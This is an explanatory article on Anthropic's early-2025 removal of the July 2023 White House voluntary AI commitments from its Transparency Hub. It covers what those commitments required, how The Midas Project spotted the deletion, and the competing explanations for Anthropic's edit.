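# Anthropic's 2025 removal of the White House AI commitments from its transparency hub

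## What seven AI companies promised the White House in July 2023

In early 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, deleted several pledges from its Transparency Hub, the part of its website where it reports on its models, enforcement and voluntary commitments. It had made the pledges to the Biden White House in July 2023, and they included sharing information about managing AI risks and researching bias and discrimination. The Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, reported the deletion, and Anthropic appears to have given no notice of it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honor its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*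 (2025). People disagreed over whether deleting the text amounted to backing out of the pledges, and the answer depends in part on what Anthropic had promised.

### Who signed

The pledges date from 21 July 2023, when President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House. All seven companies worked on generative AI, which produces text, images or other media on request. In May, Biden and Vice President Harris had met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress the executives' responsibility for safety.

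The administration presented the pledges as a stopgap. Jeff Zients, then the White House chief of staff, said it would ask Congress for more regulatory authority "to hardwire these actions so they're enduring" (quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's client note *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, 2023).

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House then called the commitments an "important bridge to government action". It announced Apple as the sixteenth company on 26 July 2024 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

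Two documents came out of the July event. People often quote the fact sheet, which lists the seven companies and summarizes their pledges for the public but is less precise than the other document. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the fact sheet in full. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the exact wording of the commitments. It names no company and has no place for a signature, although officials and reporters speak of "signing" it. The pledges in the fact sheet are broader than the exact wording in which models they cover and what kinds of content companies must mark.

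### The eight commitments

The White House sorted the eight commitments into safety, security and trust. The first safety commitment is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails or how someone could misuse it. Companies commit to doing this with their own staff and independent experts for every major public release of a new model within scope. They promise to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, what a model can do with tools or control of physical equipment, whether it can copy itself, and bias. They also promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. As WilmerHale pointed out, there is no common set of tests or benchmarks, so each company designs its own. The commitment also sets no threshold at which a company must hold a model back. A company that tested thoroughly, found something alarming and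 released the model anyway would still have done the red-teaming it promised.

The second commitment is to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The firm obligation is only to establish or join a forum where companies can develop shared standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency. The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about risks, but a company that joined a suitable one would have met the firm obligation even if it never passed on a warning.

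Under security, the companies first promise to protect model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has, in effect, copied the model. The companies agree to limit access to employees whose jobs require it, to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment, and to run a program for detecting insider threats that matches the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Each company is therefore held to its own existing practice, not to an outside security standard. The pledge covers proprietary and unreleased weights, so a company remains free to publish a model's weights.

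The other security commitment is to reward outsiders who find problems. The companies agree to set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems, or to add those systems to their existing bug bounty programs, which pay people for reporting security holes. The rewards cover unsafe model behavior as well as conventional security flaws.

The remaining four commitments come under trust. One is to help people recognize AI-generated content through watermarks (signals embedded in the content) or provenance data (a record of where it came from), along with tools for checking whether content came from a company's system. The fact sheet refers to "content" in general, but the actual wording covers only audio and visual content, and excludes material that nobody could mistake for reality and the default voices of AI assistants. This made the promise undemanding for Anthropic in particular, which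 even in July 2026 described Claude's outputs as text-based, with speech as the one addition.

Companies also commit to publishing reports on all significant new models within scope. Each report should cover the model's safety evaluations, limitations that affect how people should use it, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may omit details about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish, and they decide how much detail to give on the rest.

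The seventh commitment is to prioritize research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. The wording becomes less specific here, as companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. The eighth is to support the development of advanced AI for problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, to support training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology.

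*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each with its own criteria, to test how much an outsider could check. Two of the researchers independently judged sixteen companies on every indicator and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgments before discussion. The researchers name ambiguity in the commitments, and in how they apply to each company, as a core source of the disagreement, along with uneven documentation from the companies. Protecting children, for example, could mean stopping a model from generating abuse material or supervising how young children use a chatbot. The researchers doubt whether commitments this general are meaningful. That seems fair for the seventh and eighth commitments, but it is too harsh for the pledges on model reports and bounties, where a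 reader can at least look for the report or the bounty program.

### Which models the July text covered

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The limit to more powerful models covers five of the eight commitments, those on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, marking content and public reports. The other three, on information sharing, societal research and social problems, use the softest verbs.

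The models that the public was using on 21 July 2023 fell outside the most concrete promises. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments would reach only the next generation of models. The fact sheet has no such restriction, and in it the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release". In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Ee and O'Brien found the explicit focus on frontier models notable. That focus is defensible if new dangers are likely to appear first in the most capable models.

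It is unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the day of each release. If it refers to July 2023, the pledges apply to every later model stronger than GPT-4, which now includes a great many models. If it refers to the day of each release, the pledges don't cover a model that only matches a competitor's, and a company that was always second would never have any obligations under those five commitments. The phrase "any currently released models" fits both readings. The text also has no measure of overall power, such as a benchmark score or an amount of computing used in training.

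The White House changed the rule for the September group. Its revised text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers models more powerful than the most advanced model *of the company making the commitment*. The July rule could have left a software firm like Salesforce or Adobe with few duties, because it might never have built a model more powerful than GPT-4. Under the September rule, the firm's own next flagship counts. The September wording would also matter for Anthropic, because it would cover any new Claude more powerful than the previous best Claude, whether or not OpenAI or Google was ahead at the time.

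The headings of the eight commitments stayed the same in September, but some other edits loosened the text. The White House added that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. It also made red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law and contractual obligations, and added "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" to the list of risks to test for.

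It is not entirely clear which version applies to which company, if either is binding at all. In the September announcement, only the eight new companies made commitments that day, and nothing indicates that the original seven adopted the new wording. The July text is therefore the safer one to hold Anthropic to. Apple's case is less clear because the 2024 announcement does not identify which version Apple joined. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by judging each company on its flagship model wherever an indicator concerned a specific model.

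### What "voluntary" meant, and what the text left out

A voluntary commitment is a company's public statement of what it intends to do, and the statement itself creates no rule against abandoning it. A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. A regulation is a rule that a government agency issues under powers from the legislature, and it binds everyone it covers whether or not they agree. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, which a later president can revoke. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

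The White House wrote in the July text that the commitments were "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

The companies face no penalty for breaking the pledges. In VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights praised the promise to test models before release. He also urged Congress to legislate promptly because nobody could enforce the pledges. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raised the possibility of indirect enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of its founding statute, and it has previously found that breaking certain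 public promises may qualify. Any such case would rest on what a company had told the public, so the wording of a company's web page about its pledges could carry some legal weight.

The commitments involve outside experts in testing but "don't detail who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable", O'Brien and Miller wrote for the Associated Press in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. Two years later, Wang and colleagues called this a key design flaw because, although the companies made their promises to the White House in public, nobody created a mechanism to track what happened next.

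The commitments include public reports about models. But apart from disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures, companies did not promise to report on whether they were keeping the other commitments, and the commitments set no schedule for updates. Wang and colleagues recommend that future agreements require a transparency report six months after a company makes its commitments, with an entry for each one. Such a report would also help show whether a company had changed its behavior or had only promised what it was already doing. WilmerHale observed in 2023 that many AI companies were already red-teaming their systems.

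Finally, the text has no procedure for withdrawing. A company could leave without notifying the government, publishing a statement or giving a reason. No official body keeps a public register of current participants, so people have to infer a company's position from whatever it chooses to publish. Anthropic set up a public account of its pledges, though the July text did not require one.

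## Anthropic's tracking page and the change of president, November 2024 to January 2025

Anthropic published this account in November 2024, the month Donald Trump won the presidential election. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex on 26 November that the company had "quietly published" a list of 72 promises about the trust and safety of its Claude models. Swift called the page a "Voluntary Commitment Hub". Anthropic's policy chief said the company was trying to "walk the walk when you talk the talk", and that its voluntary effort could be the start of an industry standard. Anthropic also asked other AI companies and the wider AI community for feedback.

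The page may have had another title. People of Color in Tech, relaying The Midas Project's findings in March 2025, gave its former name as "Tracking Voluntary Commitments". One of the two names could have been a heading and the other a description. "Tracking" suggests that readers could follow Anthropic's progress on each pledge there, the kind of reporting the July 2023 text had left out.

Anthropic was not presenting voluntary pledges as sufficient. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reported that co-founder Dario Amodei had recently told a gathering of AI safety experts in San Francisco that powerful systems would need mandatory safety testing within the next year or so.

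### How Anthropic organized the page

Anthropic's archive of old versions starts with the first half of 2025, so it has no copy from the launch. One archived PDF is marked "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", which would fit a launch shortly before Swift's article, but its text is newer. It uses the name Transparency Hub, and Anthropic (2025) launched the hub on 27 February 2025. It also describes the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's study of how people use Claude at work, which first appeared in February 2025 according to the current commitments page. Anthropic evidently edited the page without updating the date, so the PDF is from late February 2025 at the earliest and could be from after the deletion that The Midas Project reported.

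So Anthropic's archive doesn't show where the original page named the 2023 White House commitments. The original probably included them, because Swift wrote that the 72 promises covered the previous 16 months. Sixteen months before late November 2024 was July 2023, when Anthropic made its pledges at the White House. The G7 and Seoul pledges that the archived copy lists most often all came later.

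The general layout probably changed little between November and the archived copy. Swift mentioned promises on risk assessment and mitigation, security and privacy, and public awareness, which are the first three main headings in the Anthropic PDF. The other two are societal impact and platform safeguards, and the latter covers sexual imagery, elections and extremist content.

Anthropic explained at the top of the page that it had arranged the content by topic because the voluntary frameworks it had joined overlapped considerably. Each topic has several short sections on what the company does, each followed by a "Related Commitments" line listing the outside pledges it relates to. The page ends with a numbered list of eight sets of pledges, with links to the full documents. The eight commitments of July 2023 together make up one of these sets. The figure of 72 presumably counts the individual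 promises within all eight sets.

The archived copy lists the 2023 White House commitments only once, as the fourth of the eight sets in the closing list. None of the 19 "Related Commitments" lines includes them. The G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, is in twelve of the lines. The Seoul AI Business Pledge is in ten, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, are in five. One line mentions the White House, but it refers to separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse that Anthropic and four other companies made in September 2024.

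The subjects of the July 2023 pledges nevertheless appear throughout the page. The table matches each pledge with the section of the archived copy closest to it in subject.

| 2023 White House commitment | Nearest section of the archived copy | What Anthropic described there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Internal and External Risk Assessments | Internal and external red teams, plus testing by the UK and US AI Safety Institutes and the evaluation group METR |
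| Sharing information about risks | Information Sharing on Risks and Threats | Founding membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards |
| Protecting model weights | Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards; Security During External Testing | Outside security assessments, two-party controls and multifactor authentication |
| Rewarding people who find problems | Post-Deployment Monitoring | Two private bug bounty programs, one for model safety and one for security |
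| Marking AI-generated content | Transparency of AI Generation | No marking, because Claude produced only text |
| Publishing reports on models | Public Report on AI Systems | A model card or addendum with each new model |
| Researching societal risks | Public Benefit Research and Support | Research on election integrity, discriminatory outputs and economic effects |
| Helping with social problems | Public Benefit Research and Support | Customers' work on cancer drugs, energy use in buildings and tutoring |

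Some entries match the commitments only loosely. The cybersecurity heading mentions insider threats, for example, but no entry below it describes the insider threat detection program that the companies promised in 2023. The entry on marking content says only that Anthropic keeps up with developments in watermarking.

In the archived copy, the lines show which of Anthropic's practices correspond to the G7 code or the Seoul pledges, but readers would have to match practices to the White House pledges themselves. If the original page had listed the 2023 commitments in the same lines, removing them would have left readers without that guide, even with every description of Anthropic's practices still in place.

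### What the signatories said after the election

Trump's victory raised the question of whether companies would keep the promises they had made to Biden. FedScoop put the question to all 16 signatories for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

Three companies gave a clear answer. Inflection said its commitments remained. Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems, said it "intends to follow through" on them and looked forward to working with the new administration. Nvidia said its position had not changed.

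Four others replied without saying whether they would keep the pledges. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the Trump administration, as it had been with Biden's, and pointed to two posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and stressed the importance of American leadership in AI. Amazon promised continued collaboration with policymakers and the AI community. Salesforce said it would keep creating guardrails with partners around the world. IBM said that AI should be transparent and explainable, but criticized mandatory third-party audits and talk of existential risk that "aren't grounded in science or reality".

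FedScoop reported that the remaining seven companies (Google, Meta, Adobe, Cohere, Palantir, Stability AI and Apple) did not reply. That left three of the 16 companies explicitly standing by the pledges. Of those three, only Inflection was among the seven companies that went to the White House in July 2023.

Little can be read into Anthropic's silence, because around the same time the company was publishing its commitments page and telling MLex what it was doing to meet the pledges. All the original signatories except Inflection gave MLex details of the steps they had taken. Anthropic said it tested new models with outside experts at the UK and US AI Safety Institutes before launch. It gave the example of its latest Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the UK institute had tested before sharing the results with its US counterpart. Inflection, which had given FedScoop a clear answer, sent MLex only a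 general statement from its chief executive about continuing its work on testing and research.

MLex asked what companies had done so far, though, while FedScoop asked what they would do under a new president. Anthropic answered the first question in some detail and declined to answer the second. A company might do that because it planned to drop the pledges, or because it saw no benefit in praising a Biden program just before Trump took office. Microsoft did the same, and had even published a report on its responsible AI work that May.

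The experts FedScoop interviewed mostly expected the pressure on companies to ease. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution predicted that compliance and safety would become lower priorities, and thought it "safe to say" that Trump would not honor the voluntary commitments in full. It was up to the companies to keep the commitments, but she made the more important point that a White House with no interest in them would stop asking about them. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute expected less pressure on companies to discuss their training data and how they had considered biased or discriminatory effects.

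Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals was less worried, because he thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the pledges covered, even if the pledges disappeared. FedScoop said it was unclear whether the companies had done the work only because of their promises to the White House. If they would have done it anyway, a change of president should make little difference to testing or security, and any early sign of change would appear in what the companies published about themselves.

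### The order that Trump revoked

The 2023 White House commitments are separate from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their pledges. Miller described the order as expanding on the commitments. Both covered subjects such as safety testing, labels for AI-generated content and discrimination, but the order applied mainly to federal agencies.

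The law firm Clifford Chance's *AI Pulse Check* counted more than a hundred actions that the order required agencies to take within a year, under eight principles including safety and security, workers' interests and civil rights. At the end of October 2024, the Biden administration reported that agencies had finished all the actions due by then. Among other things, NIST had set up the US AI Safety Institute, which tested companies' models by agreement. The Department of Commerce had moved to require reports from developers, and agencies had published guidance on generative AI and on preventing discrimination.

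Trump's campaign platform promised to repeal the order, which it called "dangerous" and accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The platform's passage on the order did not mention the companies' pledges, and Trump had not explained what in particular he disliked about the order. In *US gathers allies to talk AI safety*, O'Brien and Ortutay (2024) reported that his transition team had not responded to questions that week. During 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were among more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits that asked Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into law so that it would not depend on the order. Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis told O'Brien and Ortutay she saw no reason to expect a "180" on the institute's work.

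### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it as item (ggg) among the Biden orders and memoranda he rescinded. Trump later put the number rescinded that day at 78 in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025). In the opening section of the January order, he criticized diversity programs, border policy, climate policy and overregulation but did not mention AI. He gave no separate reason for revoking the AI order.

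The revocation did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done in the previous 15 months. Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House policy offices, to review federal actions taken under all the listed orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate.

Three days later, on 23 January, Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance" and gave White House officials 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to write an action plan to achieve this. It also ordered an immediate review of everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy, as far as the law allowed,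 and offer all available exemptions until they had finished. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

Trump's 20 January order revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order, as Trump reported in a letter of 17 March to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He had a legal reason to write, because Biden's order had amended an older emergency declaration on cyberattacks and Trump wanted Congress to know that the emergency remained in effect. People sometimes credit the 23 January order with the revocation, partly because its first section describes it as revoking "certain existing AI policies", but a later section refers to Executive Order 14110 as already revoked.

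Neither January order mentions the voluntary commitments or any company that made them. The reviews cover government actions under Biden's orders, and the first companies made their pledges before he issued Executive Order 14110. AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in the online policy archive, classifies the replacement order as applying mainly to government, not the private sector.

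The 23 January order could still have affected how companies wanted to present their work. Its first section calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and People of Color in Tech pointed out that it did not mention AI discrimination, a central concern of Biden's order. Anthropic remained free to research bias and discrimination, as it had promised in 2023, but a page presenting this as a promise to the Biden White House was now less likely to please the federal government.

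## The removal in early 2025 and how The Midas Project found it

Anthropic launched its Transparency Hub on 27 February 2025 and moved its page for tracking voluntary commitments into it. Around the same time, the company deleted pledges it had made to the White House in July 2023. The Midas Project pointed this out in a series of posts on X. The technology news site TechCrunch reported the deletion on 5 March and dated it to the previous week, when the hub launched.

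The dates suggest that Anthropic was rebuilding the page that week, so the pledges may have dropped out during the rewrite rather than been cut from a finished page, as the coverage could imply. That would not make the deletion an accident, because someone still had to decide what the new version would include.

Soon after TechCrunch's report, ZDNET covered the deletion, OODA Loop relayed the news, and People of Color in Tech published an article on 6 March, by which time Jack Clark had replied in The Midas Project's thread. These reports add little independent evidence. People of Color in Tech attributed the finding to The Midas Project and gave no sign of having compared old and new versions of the page. The finding still seems sound, because Clark did not dispute that text was missing and said Anthropic was working on a fix.

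People of Color in Tech's headline mentioned only commitments on bias and discrimination, although its article also covered the pledge to share information about risks. The title of a short news summary, *Anthropic Removes Biden-Era AI Safety Commitments Amid Policy Shift*, went further than the finding by linking the deletion to a change of policy. The Midas Project had found a change to a web page, which is not evidence that Anthropic had stopped doing any of the work it had committed to.

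### Who was watching

The Midas Project describes itself as a nonprofit founded in early 2024, and most of the people in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. It checks whether AI companies follow their stated policies, documents any backtracking and publicly presses the company until it changes course.

The Midas Project's executive director is Tyler Johnston. In *Announcing The Midas Project*, Johnston (2024) introduced it that June as an organization that would use public advocacy to get AI companies to govern themselves better. Its first campaign targeted Cognition, a startup building AI agents that write software on their own. Johnston complained that Cognition had told the public almost nothing about whether it tested its products for misuse, and called on it to publish a safety policy based on such tests. The notes to Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*,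 a podcast interview with Johnston, describe the approach as applying the animal rights movement's watchdog tactics to AI companies.

By early 2025 Johnston was also comparing successive versions of companies' documents. Posting on the forum LessWrong as tylerjohnston, he reported that OpenAI had quietly edited the o1 system card, which describes the model's safety testing. The new text acknowledged that outside testers had worked on a different version of o1 from the one OpenAI released. Johnston published a full comparison of the old and new text of both the web page and the PDF.

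He also checked OpenAI's dates. The web page still listed 5 December as its last update, and a footnote dated the new section to 19 December, but archived copies of the PDF showed that the section first appeared between 6 and 7 January. The date at the top of Anthropic's archived commitments page did not reflect its edit either, so anyone relying on either document's date would have missed the change.

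Johnston was already following Anthropic's safety policies when the company rebuilt its page. In February 2025, on the first day of the AI summit in Paris, he launched the Seoul Tracker, a report card on Anthropic and the fifteen other companies that had promised in Seoul the year before to adopt safety frameworks. He found both compliance and quality much worse than he had hoped.

He read company policies closely, so he was likely to notice when a whole set of pledges disappeared. He paid particular attention to wording that would let a company out of a promise. When Meta limited some security measures to what was "commercially practicable", he objected that this meant doing them only when it suited the company. He wrote that stating an intention in public was good but was not a commitment.

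People of Color in Tech did not explain how The Midas Project spotted Anthropic's edit. The group most likely compared the live page with a saved copy, as Johnston had just done with OpenAI. It now does this kind of work through Watchtower, a dashboard that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, according to Gallagher's article for the group's own publication, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

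### What Anthropic deleted and what it kept

The reports name two deleted pledges, one to share information about managing AI risks and one to research bias and discrimination. These are the second and seventh of the eight commitments in the July 2023 text, and both are loosely worded. Anthropic left up its pledges on AI-generated sexual images, which it had also made to the Biden White House.

It is less clear whether Anthropic deleted only those two. People of Color in Tech wrote that the deleted commitments "included" them, which suggests there were others. Anthropic lists the eight July 2023 commitments as a single item, so deleting that item would also have removed the pledges on red-teaming, model weights and public reports. Clark's reply fits this reading, because he said that Anthropic still followed the White House commitments as a whole.

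Anthropic's motive is easier to judge if we know whether it removed only the commitment on discrimination or all eight. If it removed only that one, a political motive would be hard to rule out. Most of the other seven had nothing to do with the subjects that Trump's supporters objected to, so removing the entire set would be weaker evidence of a political motive. The wording of the reports suggests, though not conclusively, that Anthropic removed all eight.

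Anthropic's archived copy names the July 2023 commitments only in its closing list, and it doesn't show whether the company ever deleted that entry. Anthropic may have made the copy before deleting the entry or after restoring it. The entry may also have stayed in place while the company deleted references elsewhere on the page. Determining which happened would require copies of the page from just before 27 February and from the first days of March. In any case, Anthropic kept describing its work on both subjects.

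### The pledges on sexual images

The pledges that stayed date from September 2024, when the White House announced that Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI had made commitments on image-based sexual abuse. The term covers sexual images of children and intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent. Generative AI made the problem worse by letting people make such images from ordinary photographs. The companies promised to source their training data responsibly, protect it from abusive images, and test their models repeatedly to prevent them from producing such images. They also agreed to remove nude images from training data where appropriate to the model's purpose.

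These commitments are much narrower than those of July 2023. They concern one kind of harm, and a company can describe fairly precisely what it is doing to address that harm. Because Claude produced only text and could not generate abusive images, Anthropic worked mostly on what users uploaded and what went into training.

Anthropic checked uploads to its own services with hash-matching, which compares them against digital fingerprints of known abusive images. It reported matches involving children to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, and was building a similar tool for intimate images of adults. It was still adopting measures to keep both kinds of material out of its training data. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, helped Anthropic recognize the signs of grooming, and Anthropic used what it learned to update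 its classifiers and test later models.

Anthropic listed these pledges under platform safeguards, a part of the page for areas that it said had "their own dedicated sets of commitments". The "Related Commitments" line there included the 2024 White House pledges and a set of child safety principles from Thorn. An editor cutting general pledges from the rest of the page would have had no particular reason to change this part.

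Anthropic kept its 2024 pledges, so it was not removing every promise it had made to Biden's White House. This is limited evidence against a political motive, because action against intimate images published without consent had support in both parties, and a company trying to avoid trouble with the new administration could safely have kept its pledges on the subject. The Senate passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish such images, in February 2025, and Melania Trump campaigned for it in early March.

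### Why Anthropic might have made the edit

No publicly known document shows Anthropic's motive. Clark told The Midas Project that the edit was not "a change in substance", but that does not explain why Anthropic made it. The proposed explanations are political caution, the pursuit of government contracts, and tidying up overlapping pledges. All three are inferred from the timing and from Anthropic's behavior before and since.

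The timing fits political caution, since Anthropic made the edit about five weeks after Trump's January orders. People of Color in Tech noted that several technology companies had removed language about diversity, equity and inclusion from their websites since the election. Of the 2023 pledges, the one to research bias and discrimination was the most likely to attract the criticism aimed at such language. Anthropic had also declined to tell FedScoop whether it would keep the pledges under Trump.

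Anthropic may also have removed the 2023 pledges because someone looking for material connected with Biden's revoked order mistook them for part of it. The archived copy calls them the "White House's Voluntary Commitments for Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI", and the order's official title used the same three adjectives. This is speculation, but it would explain why Anthropic removed the 2023 pledges and kept the ones on sexual images.

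However, Anthropic left its descriptions of research on discriminatory outputs in place, and these would have been as much of a problem as the pledge if the company had been worried about the subject. It also disagreed with the administration elsewhere. According to the news summary mentioned above, Anthropic asked for more government oversight of AI in its recommendations to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy at about that time, which was closer to Biden's approach than Trump's.

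The disagreement became more public in October 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, criticized Clark on X for a post describing AI as a mysterious creature. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic would speak honestly about AI's risks and benefits. He continued to call for a national regulatory standard and stressed that Anthropic wanted to work with the administration. This is only modest evidence about the February edit, because an executive can defend the company's views in public while a colleague quietly removes something from the website that seems likely to cause trouble for no benefit.

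A better comparison may be the change Anthropic made in February 2026 to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. It dropped a promise to pause training more powerful models if it could no longer ensure their safety. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026), published by CNN, reports that the company announced the change in a blog post and acknowledged that the old policy was out of step with the anti-regulatory mood in Washington. So the political climate influenced what Anthropic was prepared to promise, at least by 2026. Anthropic gave no such reason when it removed the White House commitments in 2025, but it might have expected a small edit to the commitments page to go unnoticed, which was hardly possible for a rewrite of its best-known safety policy.

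Government contracts are another possible reason for the edit. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025 to deploy Claude across the military, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. The edit came a few months earlier, while the White House budget office was still revising its memoranda on federal use and purchase of AI. A company hoping to sell to the government would have had some reason to review its public pages then.

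It is harder to see what deleting the pledges would have achieved. They did not restrict sales to the government, and nobody has reported that an agency objected to them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all established federal suppliers, had made the same pledges in July 2023, so the pledges did not set Anthropic apart from its competitors. The deletion would have helped only if an official would otherwise have read the page and held one of the voluntary commitments against the company.

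Anthropic also put the Pentagon contract at risk in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline to roll back the company's safeguards or lose the contract, and threatened what was in effect a government blacklist. According to CNN's source, Anthropic was unwilling to give way on AI-controlled weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. This makes it less plausible that Anthropic would abandon its principles for a contract. Still, deleting a reference to an old pledge is a much smaller concession than dropping a limit on weapons, and a company might delete the reference to improve its chances of keeping the limit.

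General commercial pressure doesn't explain the edit well. Gallagher argues that companies weaken their safety policies because a firm that slows down loses ground to its competitors. That reasonably explains the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which could have required Anthropic to stop training a model. But sharing information about risks and researching bias would not delay a release, and there was no penalty for neglecting them, so Anthropic gained almost nothing by removing those commitments from its website.

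The tidying explanation has the best support in Anthropic's own text, since the company said it arranged the page by topic because the frameworks overlap. The two pledges named in the reports illustrate this overlap. The section on sharing information about risks is tagged with the G7 code and both sets of Seoul pledges, and the section containing the research on discrimination is tagged with the G7 code and one of the Seoul sets. An editor could have concluded that the 2023 promises added nothing to either section. The explanation also accounts for the timing, since the hub launched that week, and for the survival of the pledges on sexual images, which no general framework on the page covers in the same detail.

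But overlap doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the 2023 pledges in particular. All but one of the "Related Commitments" lines that name the Frontier AI Safety Commitments also name the G7 code and the Seoul AI Business Pledge, so an editor removing duplicates could have started there. Anthropic has also continued to list overlapping pledges together, and by July 2026 it had added a fourth name, the Trusted Tech Alliance, to one of those lines on its *Voluntary commitments* page. The company was evidently willing to cite several frameworks for the same work, so whoever revised the page must have considered the 2023 pledges more dispensable than the others.

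Anthropic may have removed the commitments for an innocent reason. The 2023 pledges were the oldest of the general sets, and an editor might have assumed that the later G7 and Seoul texts had superseded them. Another possible reason is that the president who obtained the pledges had left office and his successor was hostile to his AI policy. A person revising the page could have had both reasons in mind without being told to remove anything for political reasons. Either way, a sentence on the new page would have been enough to tell readers about the change. Anthropic had described the page as "raising the bar on transparency", according to People of Color in Tech, but it left an outside group to announce the deletion.

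## Anthropic's reply and what the page has said since

Within hours of TechCrunch's report of 5 March 2025, Anthropic told the site that it remained committed to the pledges it had made under Biden and that its Transparency Hub still described its work on them. It also promised to add a section showing where its progress aligned with the commitments.

Jack Clark made some of the same points in his posts to The Midas Project's thread. He wrote that the edit "isn't a change in substance", that it "has caused some confusion", and that Anthropic was working on a fix. He also wrote, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments." People of Color in Tech, which quoted these words, summarized Clark as explaining that the removal was not intentional. But he denied only that Anthropic had changed what it was doing, which doesn't rule out a deliberate edit. His promise of a fix does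 suggest that Anthropic thought the new page was misleading. Neither Clark nor the company gave a reason for the edit in these replies.

Anthropic also told ZDNET that its practices predated the agreement with the White House. If so, the company was unlikely to abandon them just because it no longer cited the agreement, which supports Clark's denial. But it would also mean that the pledges added little beyond a public record that others could hold Anthropic to, and the company had just deleted part of that record.

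Anthropic's own dates only partly support the remark. It published its Constitutional AI method, which trains a model against a written set of principles, in 2022, well before the White House event. But it dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first thing described on the commitments page, to September 2023, two months after the event. The policy therefore wasn't one of the practices that predated the pledges, though the order of events doesn't show that the pledges prompted it.

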